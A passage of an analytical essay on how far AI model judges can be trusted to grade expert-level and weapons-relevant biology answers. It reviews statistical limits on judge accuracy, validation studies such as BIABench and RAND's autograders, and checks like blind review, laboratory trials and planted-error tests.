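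On very hard tests, the theorem covers fewer cases than it seems to. It can apply only if the candidate passes at least half the time, and even then a judge's agreement may exceed b although the judge knows less than the candidate. Suppose a candidate gets half of a set of open-ended questions right. The judge knows the answers to 80% of the questions the candidate gets right and none of the ones it gets wrong, so the judge could answer only 40% of the questions itself. If the judge never makes the same mistake as the candidate, it fails every wrong answer, its agreement is 0.90 and the gain is 3. If it makes the same mistake on 40% of the questions the candidate gets wrong, the gain falls to 1.2.

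On hard open-ended questions, shared mistakes can matter more than which model knows more, and using several judges may not remove them. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports an experiment in which 14 models checked whether other models' outputs were valid. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, and only 2% were caught by every model.

### MMLU, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain for real judges and candidates. They used each judge's MMLU answers as the answer key and marked the candidates against it. The gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often far below 2, and it stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

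MT-Bench is closer to grading written answers. Experts and GPT-4 each compared responses from pairs of models and chose the better one. The researchers treated the experts' majority verdict as correct and dropped ties. The gain came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

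A judge may do better if it can express doubt instead of choosing between pass and fail. The researchers tested this on MMLU by using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the candidate's answer as its grade. The gain rose in every case and slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, but it stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The paper also reviews other studies that applied the same kind of correction, and they rarely found gains above 1.5 and never reached 2.

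Judges are still useful, because halving the expert work would save considerable effort for a panel as large as the one Gupta and colleagues assembled. But evaluators would need the same order of magnitude of expert grades, and they would need new ones for every candidate.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem compares how well the candidate does the task with how well the judge grades it, so it is weak where grading an answer is much easier than producing one, as in 3-SAT. Dorner and colleagues accept this and add that a specialised judge could also beat the limit, given plenty of training data. For weapons-relevant protocols, that would require a large collection of reliably graded answers, which evaluators are short of.

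Evaluators might also group the questions by subject, because a judge that is weaker overall can still be stronger in some subjects. The researchers calculated the gain in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the gain stayed below 2 in every subject. It exceeded 2 in six subjects when the stronger Claude model judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

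A January 2026 revision of the paper states explicitly that the proof covers only samples drawn without regard to earlier results. An evaluator could instead send experts more of the answers whose grades are likely to be informative. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that does this but keeps some randomness in the selection, so that the result doesn't depend on the judges being accurate. In robustness tests, its guarantees held when all the judges were too generous, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of the items. Although human grades still served as the truth, the method needed fewer of them than the alternatives did, with the largest relative savings on small budgets.

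### What the judge's error rates are worth

To test whether a candidate is below a threshold, evaluators can convert the threshold into the pass rate the judge would report. If the threshold is a true pass rate of 80%, a judge with p = 0.90 and q = 0.80 would pass 76% of the answers from a candidate exactly at the threshold (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20). The evaluators then check whether the judge's pass rate for the actual candidate is convincingly below 76%.

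A convincing result has to allow for uncertainty in p and q. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that does this and limits the chance of clearing an unsafe model to about 5%, or whatever level the evaluator sets. It also gives the condition under which this test is more likely than expert grades alone to clear a safe model. The judge in this example narrowly fails that condition for a candidate with a true pass rate of 70%, so the evaluators would do about as well to use only the expert grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge is more precise than human grading only for some combinations of error rates and pass rates.

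The loss comes from having to estimate p and q. If evaluators knew both exactly, every additional judge grade would help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives the gain in that case as 1 + (N/n)ρ², where N is the number of judge grades and n the number of expert grades. With 10,000 judge grades, the 100 expert grades in the example would be equivalent to about 3,225 instead of 145.

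This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose theorem applies when evaluators have to learn the judge's error rates from the expert grades. The difference between 145 and 3,225 gives evaluators a reason to assume values for p and q instead, but wrong values would bias the estimated pass rate. If evaluators took p to be 0.95 when it was 0.90, they would put the pass rate at about 84% instead of 90%, and more judge grades would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

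*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a compromise in which evaluators assume only that p and q lie within certain bounds. They derive each bound from the expert grades, using a range that should contain the true value with 75% probability. Measuring q is hard when the candidate model is strong, because few of its answers are wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, experts find only about ten wrong answers in 100. If the judge marks eight of those as wrong, the range for q is roughly 0.60 to 0.88.

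In the paper's experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, bounds reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Setting separate bounds according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Those reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more expert grades, and they occur mostly when evaluators have few expert grades. The method introduces a small bias, so a proof about unbiased methods does not apply to it.

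### Reusing last year's correction

Evaluators may want to save expert time by measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct its scores for later candidates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the same correction is applied to two models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. Negative values mean Qwen appears to be ahead.

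| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges ranked the weaker model above the stronger one, and the shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen. On p + q − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 scored 0.18 and 0.53. The shared correction ignores this difference, which distorts the comparison between the two models, and the formula enlarges the distortion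 when the judge is poor.

Separate corrections of the weighted kind described above gave the right direction but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when a judge is this weak. Two subjects and two small candidates don't establish a general rule, but the finding is consistent with the reversal that Dorner and colleagues proved. In a weapons test, the new candidate is likely to differ from the old ones in ways that change a judge's error rates, for example by giving right answers the judge doesn't recognise.

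### When the experts are wrong too

All these methods pull the judge's score towards the experts' score, so the corrected score includes any mistakes the experts make. *Noisy but Valid* warns that any bias in the human grades carries over into its certificates.

Suppose the candidate is again right 90% of the time, but the experts pass only 80% of its right answers, because many are beyond them, and fail 80% of its wrong ones. The experts' score is then 74% (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20), while the judge's uncorrected score was 83%. With enough expert grades, prediction-powered inference would move the estimate from 83% to 74%, further from the true 90%. If the threshold were 80%, the candidate would be above it before the correction and below it afterwards. The margin of error would shrink as usual, because it reflects only sampling error.

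False fails, where experts mark correct answers wrong, are the natural result when a candidate is more accurate than its graders. Experts can also pass wrong answers, and the two kinds of mistake can partly cancel.

The theorem's imperfect grader can be a human. Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade, and the same reasoning extends to specialists. In the example, the experts give the true verdict on 80% of answers and the candidate is right on 90%, so the experts meet the theorem's conditions for a weak judge. If evaluators had true grades for 20 answers, perhaps from laboratory measurements, combining them with unlimited grades from these experts would be at most as useful as having 40 true grades alone.

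Under the twofold limit, neither experts nor a model judge can add much to a small set of true grades if the candidate is more accurate than they are. The limit is therefore no reason to prefer experts to a judge at the frontier. Without any true grades, an evaluator has an estimate of 83% from the judge and 74% from the experts, and cannot tell from those grades alone which is closer to the truth.

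## Whether agreement with experts can show that a judge surpasses them

Evaluators rarely have true grades to test a judge against. Instead, they usually have experts grade a sample of the same answers and count how often the judge agrees with them. This treats the expert's verdict as the truth, so when the judge is right and the expert is wrong, the evaluators record a mistake by the judge.

Suppose an expert gives the right verdict on 80% of 1,000 answers, a judge does so on 90%, and their errors are unrelated.

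| Expert | Judge | Answers | What the evaluators record for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Mistaken |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Mistaken, although the judge is right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Correct, although both are wrong |

The judge and the expert agree on 740 answers, or 74%. The judge is the better grader, but that figure alone would make it look like a poor substitute for the expert. A perfect judge would agree with this expert on 80% of the answers, and a judge that copied all the expert's mistakes would agree on 100%.

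If verdicts are simply pass or fail, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. Let d be the share of answers on which they disagree, and w the share of those on which the judge is right. The judge's accuracy minus the expert's is then

d(2w − 1).

In the table, d is 0.26 and w is about 0.69, which gives the 10-point difference. The difference cannot exceed d, so a judge that agrees with an expert on 97% of answers is at most 3 points more accurate than that expert on those answers. Very high agreement is therefore some evidence that the judge is not much more accurate than the expert, at least on the answers tested. The agreement rate determines d but not w, which can be measured only by finding out who was right when the judge and the expert disagreed.

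### When experts disagree with each other

When experts disagree, a judge can't agree with all of them. Suppose a pool of experts is unanimous on 70% of answers and splits 70 to 30 on the rest. If evaluators compare a judge with one expert drawn at random, the judge can expect at most 91% agreement (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70), which requires always siding with the majority. A judge that sides with the minority on every split answer can expect 79%, even if the minority is right each time.

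Two experts drawn at random from this pool agree on about 87% of answers, so the judge that follows the majority agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. In HumanAgencyBench, OpenAI's o3 likewise agreed with crowdworkers more than they agreed with each other. Such a result would prove that the judge is the better grader if everyone's errors were unrelated. In that case, two experts who are each right 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of answers, less than the 74% that the better judge reached in the table.

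But experts who learned from the same textbooks share some errors, and a judge trained on the same literature can learn what most of them would say. It would then reach 91% even if the majority were wrong on every split answer. Closer agreement shows that the judge predicts the typical expert well. That may make it better than one expert on a bad day, but it isn't evidence that the judge detects anything the whole panel misses.

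Human graders can disagree widely. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of only 63% and 66% between annotators on two well-known sets of preference comparisons. Partly for this reason, they test judges without human labels, by checking whether a judge keeps its preference when the answers swap places and whether its preferences form a coherent ranking. To validate these measures, they compared them with established tests of judges and found rank correlations of about 0.79 to 0.89. One of those tests uses human labels as the correct answers, so the support for their method still depends partly on human judgment.

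### RAND's graders for biology answers

RAND has published two of the most relevant validation studies. In one, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 11 language models answered biology questions and wrote protocols for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. A model judge then graded the answers with rubrics. The tested models are now old, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scoring highest.

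In preliminary checks, the judge reached "parity" with human experts who used the same rubrics. Persaud and colleagues say that automated tests of this kind may be feasible, but they want a more rigorous study of the judge's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. They also say that problems in rubric design remain, such as how to treat the order of steps. Even a firm finding of parity would show only that the judge applies the rubric as experts do, including any errors in the rubric.

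*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded work. The simplest gave the judge the whole rubric in one prompt. The others had a model rewrite the rubric, graded each required item separately, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or tuned the prompt automatically on artificial examples. Error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert grade, as a fraction of the scale. The table gives the error for GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric.

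| Set | What the graders marked | Expert grade | GPT-4.1's error | Error of the comparison grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | Two or three graders, combined | 0.134 | 0.159 (non-experts) |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers on biology techniques | Average of three doctoral-level biologists | 0.120 | 0.187 (non-experts) |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by AI agents to obtain a DNA sequence from a supplier | One doctoral-level biologist | 0.038 | 0.129 (GPT-4.1 nano) |
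| HarmBench | 596 replies to harmful requests | Sum of three human grades | 0.098 | 0.346 (Prometheus) |

The plain rubric generally did best, and elaborate methods could make grading much less accurate. On HarmBench, having a model rewrite the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436. The headline finding is that the plain rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The 9-point cut was on TwistDNA, relative to GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. The cuts on HarmBench were 21 to 25 points, relative to Prometheus, a specialised judge built on an older and weaker model. Neither comparison included an expert, so the figures measure only how much a good judge improves on a poor one.

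Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. For BioTAQ, three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 answers in about four hours. After allowing for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 points lower than the assistants', but the difference was not statistically significant. On a sample of the essays, GPT-4.1 beat three administrative assistants by a statistically significant 3 points. The researchers describe both comparisons as small pilots.

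Grading the BioTAQ answers was probably well within the biologists' ability, because the answers came from Mistral-7B, a small early model. The standard they set is therefore trustworthy, but the test is a weak guide to how the judge would do on answers at the limits of an expert's knowledge.

Dev and colleagues suspect their sets may already be too easy to measure further improvement, partly because some of the expert labels may be wrong. If a label is wrong, a judge that corrected the expert's mistake would have a higher measured error. On TwistDNA, where only one biologist graded each attempt, the remaining error of 0.038 could come from the judge, the biologist or both.

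### Rare failures in microscopy

A more recent study, *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), validated current judges item by item. It gave AI agents 16 tasks in analysing microscope images, each rebuilt from a published biological study. A program scored each agent's results against the published results. Separately, a model judge that can read images scored how the agent had worked, using its code, figures and reports. The judge's rubric contained yes-or-no items, weighted as critical, major or minor.

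A cell biologist on the research team checked the adopted judge, Claude Sonnet 5, by reviewing 20 of the agents' runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The biologist and the judge both reached a verdict on 922 items and agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. The judge passed 68 of the 251 items that the biologist had failed (27%), but failed only 48 of the 671 that the biologist had passed (7%).

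Even these figures leave out some failures, because they cover only items on which both the biologist and the judge reached a verdict. The biologist failed another 67 items that the judge had left undecided, possibly because the judge hadn't received the relevant files. Altogether, the judge failed 183 of the 318 items that the biologist failed, or 58%, which would be hard to guess from an agreement rate of 87%.

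Pan and colleagues tried two other judges on the same runs. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the biologist about as often, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.67. But Opus 5 passed 33% of the items that the biologist had failed, while Gemini passed 23%. An evaluator who compared only their kappas would miss that Opus 5 is considerably more lenient.

The problem is clearest in the critical items. Sonnet 5 and the biologist both reached verdicts on 221 of them and agreed on 97%. The biologist failed only eight, and Sonnet 5 caught four of those. A judge that passed every critical item without reading anything would have agreed with the biologist on 213 of the 221, or 96%. The 97% agreement is therefore almost no evidence that Sonnet 5 can detect a serious failure.

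Kappa gives a better warning. The reported figures imply that the judge also failed about three of the 213 items that the biologist had passed. With so few failures on either side, chance alone would produce agreement of about 93%, so kappa is

(0.968 − 0.934) / (1 − 0.934) ≈ 0.52.

Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.77, because the estimate depends heavily on eight items. The judge's miss rate on failures is just as uncertain. If the eight items were independent, missing four of them would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

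### When the rare event is a success

In a weapons test, the rare event may be a success. Suppose a candidate writes 221 protocols for a task beyond most specialists, and eight of them would work. A judge with the same error pattern would pass four of the eight, along with three that wouldn't work. It would report seven successes, close to the true eight, and would again agree with the truth 97% of the time. Yet it would have rejected half of the working protocols, and nearly half of those it passed would be useless. A judge that failed every protocol would agree with the truth 96% of the time and report that the candidate had no such ability.

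Experts could read all seven protocols that the judge passed. Finding the ones it missed is much harder, because there are only four among 214. A random sample of 50 rejected protocols would contain about one of them on average, and an expert would have to recognise that it works. If the experts share the judge's blind spot, they will reject the working protocol too, and the evaluators will record the judge's error as a correct verdict.

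Evaluators should therefore report a judge's overall agreement with experts, the share of expert-passed answers that the judge failed, and how many answers the experts passed. In a danger test, that last number may be too small to show how often the judge misses a success.

### Agreement on work that was wrong

Pan and colleagues could also check the agents' results against the right ones, which the original studies supplied. Over the 20 reviewed runs, the biologist's scores for how the agents had worked did not predict the scores for their results (the correlation was −0.03). The biologist gave between 0.74 and 0.82 to five runs whose results scored below 0.1.

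One agent's analysis, which may or may not be in that sample, shows how this can happen. The agent counted bright spots in cell nuclei with a standard method and delivered tables, images and a description of what it did. Because it never checked its detection settings against the images, it found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus in normal samples, while the reference analysis found 36. The judge gave the work 0.87, although its results scored 0.02.

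The rubric was meant to measure whether an agent worked and reported its work professionally, and many of its items concern details such as scale bars and figure legends, so its failure to predict correct results is not a serious flaw. But the study shows that a judge can agree well with an expert about the quality of work that is wrong. On the same 20 runs, the judge's scores correlated with the results at 0.28, higher than the biologist's. Twenty runs are far too few to conclude that the judge was the better guide, but if it was, its disagreements with the biologist would still have lowered its agreement score.

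Most written protocols in a weapons test have no measured result to compare with. An evaluator who validates a judge on them could compare its verdicts only with the expert's, and would not discover when the judge and the expert had both approved a method that fails.

### What the reporting standard asks

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has three criteria for chemical and biological tests that a model grades. First, developers should name the judge model and describe any changes they made to it. Second, they should describe the rubric, the instructions and how the judge reached its grades. For full credit, they should also include an example prompt, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, and say whether they combined several grades for each answer.

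Third, developers should state whether they checked the judge against human experts, against another model judge or not at all. For full credit, developers that did a check must report a measure of agreement and say whether the check covered all or part of the test. If they used human experts, they must also say how many there were and what qualifications those experts had. Developers that did no check can still earn full credit by briefly explaining why.

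A model report could satisfy all three criteria without giving any evidence that the judge grades above expert level. The best result the third criterion calls for is high agreement with experts, and high agreement with another model may only reflect gaps in knowledge that both models share. The standard covers the quality of reporting and explicitly leaves the quality of the test to readers, so this is not a failure of the standard. The information would still help readers, who could see, for instance, that a developer had validated its judge on a tenth of the answers, and ask whether that tenth included the hard ones.

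The standard would be more useful here if it called for developers to report how disagreements between experts and the judge were resolved. It already calls for them to flag disagreements between human graders that have important implications for the capability assessment. Doing the same for disagreements with the judge would take a few sentences.

Developers can also remove the evidence by dropping disputed cases. In one of the standard's invented examples of good reporting, three graders discuss their differences and drop the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. In another, the developers discard questions whose rubrics two experts dispute. Both practices make the remaining grades more reliable but, like deleting questions with disputed keys, they remove cases where a model might know more than the experts.

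### Parity at a lower price

Defenders of model judges can reply that matching experts is useful enough. An evaluator who can grade thousands of answers to an expert's standard can test every version of a model during training, or ask for a hundred attempts at each task. Repeated attempts matter for safety because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may look harmless if experts have time to grade only five. If the judge can recognise the successful attempt, the evaluator learns something the experts would probably have missed, even though the judge grades no more accurately than they do.

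Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with GPT-4.1 takes less than a thousandth of the time and money that their non-expert graders required. Even at the rates of a common crowdwork platform, people would cost more than 400 times as much. Specialists are usually paid more than research assistants, so the saving over specialists is probably larger. But this cost estimate comes from the later RAND study, while the evidence of parity with specialists comes from the earlier one and was preliminary. Expert grades are also still needed to correct the judge's errors, and when the candidate is strong, a judge can replace only a limited number of expert grades.

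### Reviewing the disagreements blind

The other reply is that evaluators can find out who was right. They can ask new experts to decide each case where the judge and the expert disagree, without telling them which verdict came from the model. The share of cases decided in the judge's favor estimates w in the formula above. If that share is convincingly above one half, the judge is more accurate than the first expert on those answers, which agreement alone could not show.

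Reviewing only the disagreements takes much less work than grading everything again. In the BIABench check, Sonnet 5 and the biologist disagreed on 116 of 922 items. If new reviewers sided with the judge on 60% of these, the judge would be about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the biologist overall. At 40%, it would be about 2.5 points less accurate. To rule out a tie, the reviewers would have to side with the same grader on roughly 70 of the 116 items, or more if items from the same run tend to favor the same grader.

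Hiding the names is not enough to make such a review blind, because reviewers can often recognise a model's reasons by their length and polish. The number of claims may also sway them, as in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments. An editor could reduce both sets of reasons to the same short form, with the supporting evidence attached. The evaluators should also mix in cases on which the judge and the first expert agreed, so that reviewers can find errors that both made.

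The reviewers' ability limits what the method can show. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of the disagreements, but reviewers can identify the right side only 80% of the time. They would side with the judge in 62% of cases (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20), so its advantage would look smaller than it is. If they were guessing, they would split evenly however good the judge was. If they shared the first expert's misconceptions, they would side with the expert even when the judge was right, and proper blinding would not prevent this.

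Blind review is therefore most convincing when reviewers can confirm a verdict independently, as they could with the lysozyme heating step. For an untested step in a weapons-relevant protocol, reviewers are in much the same position as the expert whose verdict is in dispute.

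## What could check a judge where experts cannot

Blind review fails when the reviewers can't tell whether a disputed step works. With lysozyme, someone can settle the dispute by running the column and measuring the enzyme. Evaluators can also check a judge in other ways that don't rely on an expert's opinion of the answer. They can plant a mistake and see whether the grade falls, ask about results the judge can't have read, or search the judge's verdicts for contradictions.

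### Carrying out the protocol

Evaluators could check a judge in the laboratory by having it grade a batch of harmless protocols, carrying out the protocols, and comparing the grades with the results. They would have to run the protocols the judge failed as well as those it passed, because otherwise they could not tell how many working protocols it had missed. Suppose the judge passes 30 of 60 protocols and 24 of those work, so 80% of its passes are correct. If 9 of the 30 it failed would also have worked, it has missed 9 of 33 working protocols, or 27%.

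*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) does part of this. It gives AI agents three molecular biology tasks, one of which is to write a program that makes a pipetting robot join pieces of DNA. A simulator and fixed criteria, such as correct volumes and incubation, determine the score, so neither a person nor a model has to grade. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or similar experience spent 175 hours attempting the three tasks. They averaged 0.20 on the robot task, where two of the models scored a perfect 1.00. The biologists had to write code, which Liu and colleagues think may have understated their ability.

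The researchers then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface and the starting DNA concentrations. It calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When a program wouldn't load, a human assistant gave the model the error message and the model corrected the program. The robot assembled the DNA in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the product.

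The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the program loaded. If anything, the simulator score understated what the model could do with a little help. But three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system with a 37% success rate would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers also chose a model that had scored highly, so the experiment can't show whether a low score predicts failure.

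A judge can be tested against more experiments when a robot can do the work and an instrument can measure the result. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes a project in which GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 small protein-making reactions, which an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks carried out over six months. A judge could have predicted each reaction's yield. However, few written protocols are as uniform as these reactions, and people had chosen the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 worked.

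### When written help doesn't carry over to the bench

The largest laboratory trial so far measured how much models help novices, rather than whether a grade is right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from counted living cells, sequenced DNA and measured the amount of virus, so no one had to judge a written plan.

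The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. With models, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

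On computer tasks the effect was much larger. Zhang and colleagues gave novices the DNA design task from ABC-Bench, and those with models scored 0.778, compared with 0.167 for those without. In the laboratory trial, participants with models asked for DNA fragments and reagents sooner than the others but chose the correct ones about as often. The two studies used different people and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Even so, a high score for designing DNA on a computer is an unreliable guide to what a novice will achieve in the laboratory.

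Specialists hadn't foreseen the result either. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The trial's paper reports the forecasts as 12% success without models and 27% with them. Grading an answer and forecasting a trial are different skills, but an expert who grades a plan on how much it would help someone is making a forecast of this kind.

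The novices' lack of hands-on practice, which no written answer can supply, may explain only part of the trial's result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A competent grader could have marked those answers down. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's result may not hold for them.

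A failed experiment is therefore ambiguous evidence about a grade. Let a be the share of protocols that are sound and h the chance that a worker carries out a sound one successfully, and assume that unsound ones never work. Among failed attempts, the share with a sound protocol is

a(1 − h) / (1 − ah).

If 70% of protocols are sound and a novice succeeds with 30% of the sound ones, 62% of the novice's failures happen with a sound protocol. An evaluator who counted every failure as the judge's mistake would be wrong more often than right. If an experienced technician succeeds with 95% of the sound ones, the figure falls to about 10%. Evaluators who want to check a judge should use experienced technicians or a robot, and use novices only in studies of uplift.

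Such trials are also slow. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher helped to run it. Four leading models were launched while it was under way. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to validate the quicker tests in between. That would work for a judge as long as its error rates stayed the same from one candidate to the next, but they differed in Fiedler's comparison of two small models.

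### Planting a mistake

Evaluators can run a planted-error test without a laboratory if a sound protocol already exists. They change one detail so that the protocol will fail, have the judge grade both versions, and see whether the grade falls. They also need to test changes that make no difference, because a judge that marks down anything unfamiliar would catch every planted error.

| Change to a sound lysozyme protocol | What the grade should do |
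|---|---|
| The buffer goes from pH 9 to pH 12, so lysozyme no longer sticks to the column | Fall |
| The chemist loads the egg white in salty buffer | Fall |
| Volumes appear in microlitres instead of millilitres, with the numbers converted | Stay the same |
| Several sentences appear twice | Not rise |
| Crystallisation replaces the column, with correct instructions | Stay high |

Tests of this kind are common for ordinary model judges. *MAWILE* (2026) traces them to earlier work such as FBI, a 2024 test that put known faults into answers to see whether judges noticed them. *BabelJudge* (2026) corrupts numbers, deletes names, and shuffles sentences. It also pads answers with repetition to catch judges that reward length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs changes that should reverse a verdict with changes to layout or wording that shouldn't.

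The planted change needs checking, because a good judge could seem to have missed an error when the change did no harm. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges that grade answers against supplied documents, has a model alter one fact on which the answer depends and rewrite every passage that mentions it. An altered item counts only if it passes five checks, including whether the altered fact changes the answer.

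Evaluators can test a judge by altering the rubric instead of the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the grading criterion in each. The judge's verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small, old model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only by reading them, so bad reversals may explain some of the failures. Even so, the rates are low enough to suggest that the judge often graded by its own general impression.

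A planted-error test can show that a judge surpasses experts, which measuring its agreement with them cannot, because only the person who planted the error needs to know where it is. Suppose a laboratory has found by experiment that changing one ingredient makes a protocol fail, and few specialists know this. If other specialists, grading blind, catch the fault in 30% of the altered protocols and the judge catches it in 70%, with no more false alarms on the sound versions, the judge is better at catching that kind of fault.

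The test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant. An isolated wrong number may also be easier to notice than a misconception that runs through a whole answer, and a capable candidate is more likely to make the second kind of error. The starting protocol also has to be sound. If only an expert's opinion supports it, the test has the same limit as the expert.

Free-form answers bring back the grading problem. *LabCompiler* (2026) tested models on repairing 2,000 laboratory protocols that contained four kinds of deliberate fault. Model judges scored the repairs, because knowing the fault doesn't settle whether a particular written repair would work. Two experts with three to five years' experience graded a 30% sample without seeing the judges' scores. Across the tasks they audited, their overall scores came within 2 percentage points of the judges'. This is reassuring about average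 scores, but it is weak evidence that the judges scored individual repairs accurately.

### Results the judge cannot have read

A judge may give the right grade because it has memorized the published result, which won't help it grade a new proposal. Evaluators can rule this out by using experiments that a laboratory has finished but not published. The judge grades several predicted outcomes, and the evaluators compare its grades with the actual outcome. The unpublished study that let an expert confidently assess GPT-5.5's proposal served the same purpose for a human grader.

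*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from private records of drug discovery and genomics work. In each task, an AI agent sees what the laboratory knew at some point and has to choose the next experiment. The researchers score that choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Using private records excludes most help from memory, but the laboratory's decision is also an expert opinion, and an agent that found a better experiment would lose marks. Records of how experiments turned out would be a better check on a judge.

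*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to this. Its agents analyse data on which genes are active in which parts of a tissue. Many of the tasks test an unpublished result or are structured so that remembering the literature is unlikely to be enough. The researchers kept a conclusion only if they could reproduce it from the data, and a program checks whether the agent reached it. Four model judges separately scored how each agent had worked, using rubrics written by people who knew the answer.

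Given one successful and one unsuccessful run, the judges gave the successful run the higher average score 79% of the time. But only 34% of the runs in the top tenth by score had reached the right conclusion. Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *scBench-Long*, which used data on individual cells. There, the top tenth contained fewer than half of the successful runs, so experts who read only those runs would have missed most of the successes. These figures probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because the judges were scoring partial progress and the program rejects some valid conclusions that its authors hadn't anticipated.

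Researchers can also create a result that nobody has read about. For one task, *scBench-Long* swapped two labels in data on immune cells and tumours but left the measurements unchanged, so an agent that examined the measurements could discover the swap. Many models reported what the biology literature would predict, or only partly followed the altered data. A judge with the same habit would fail a candidate for correctly reporting a surprising result.

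Unpublished results are scarce, and each is a safe test only until it appears in print or in a later model's training data. If a new result is unsurprising, a judge may predict it from similar published work and still fail on something unfamiliar.

### Catching contradictions

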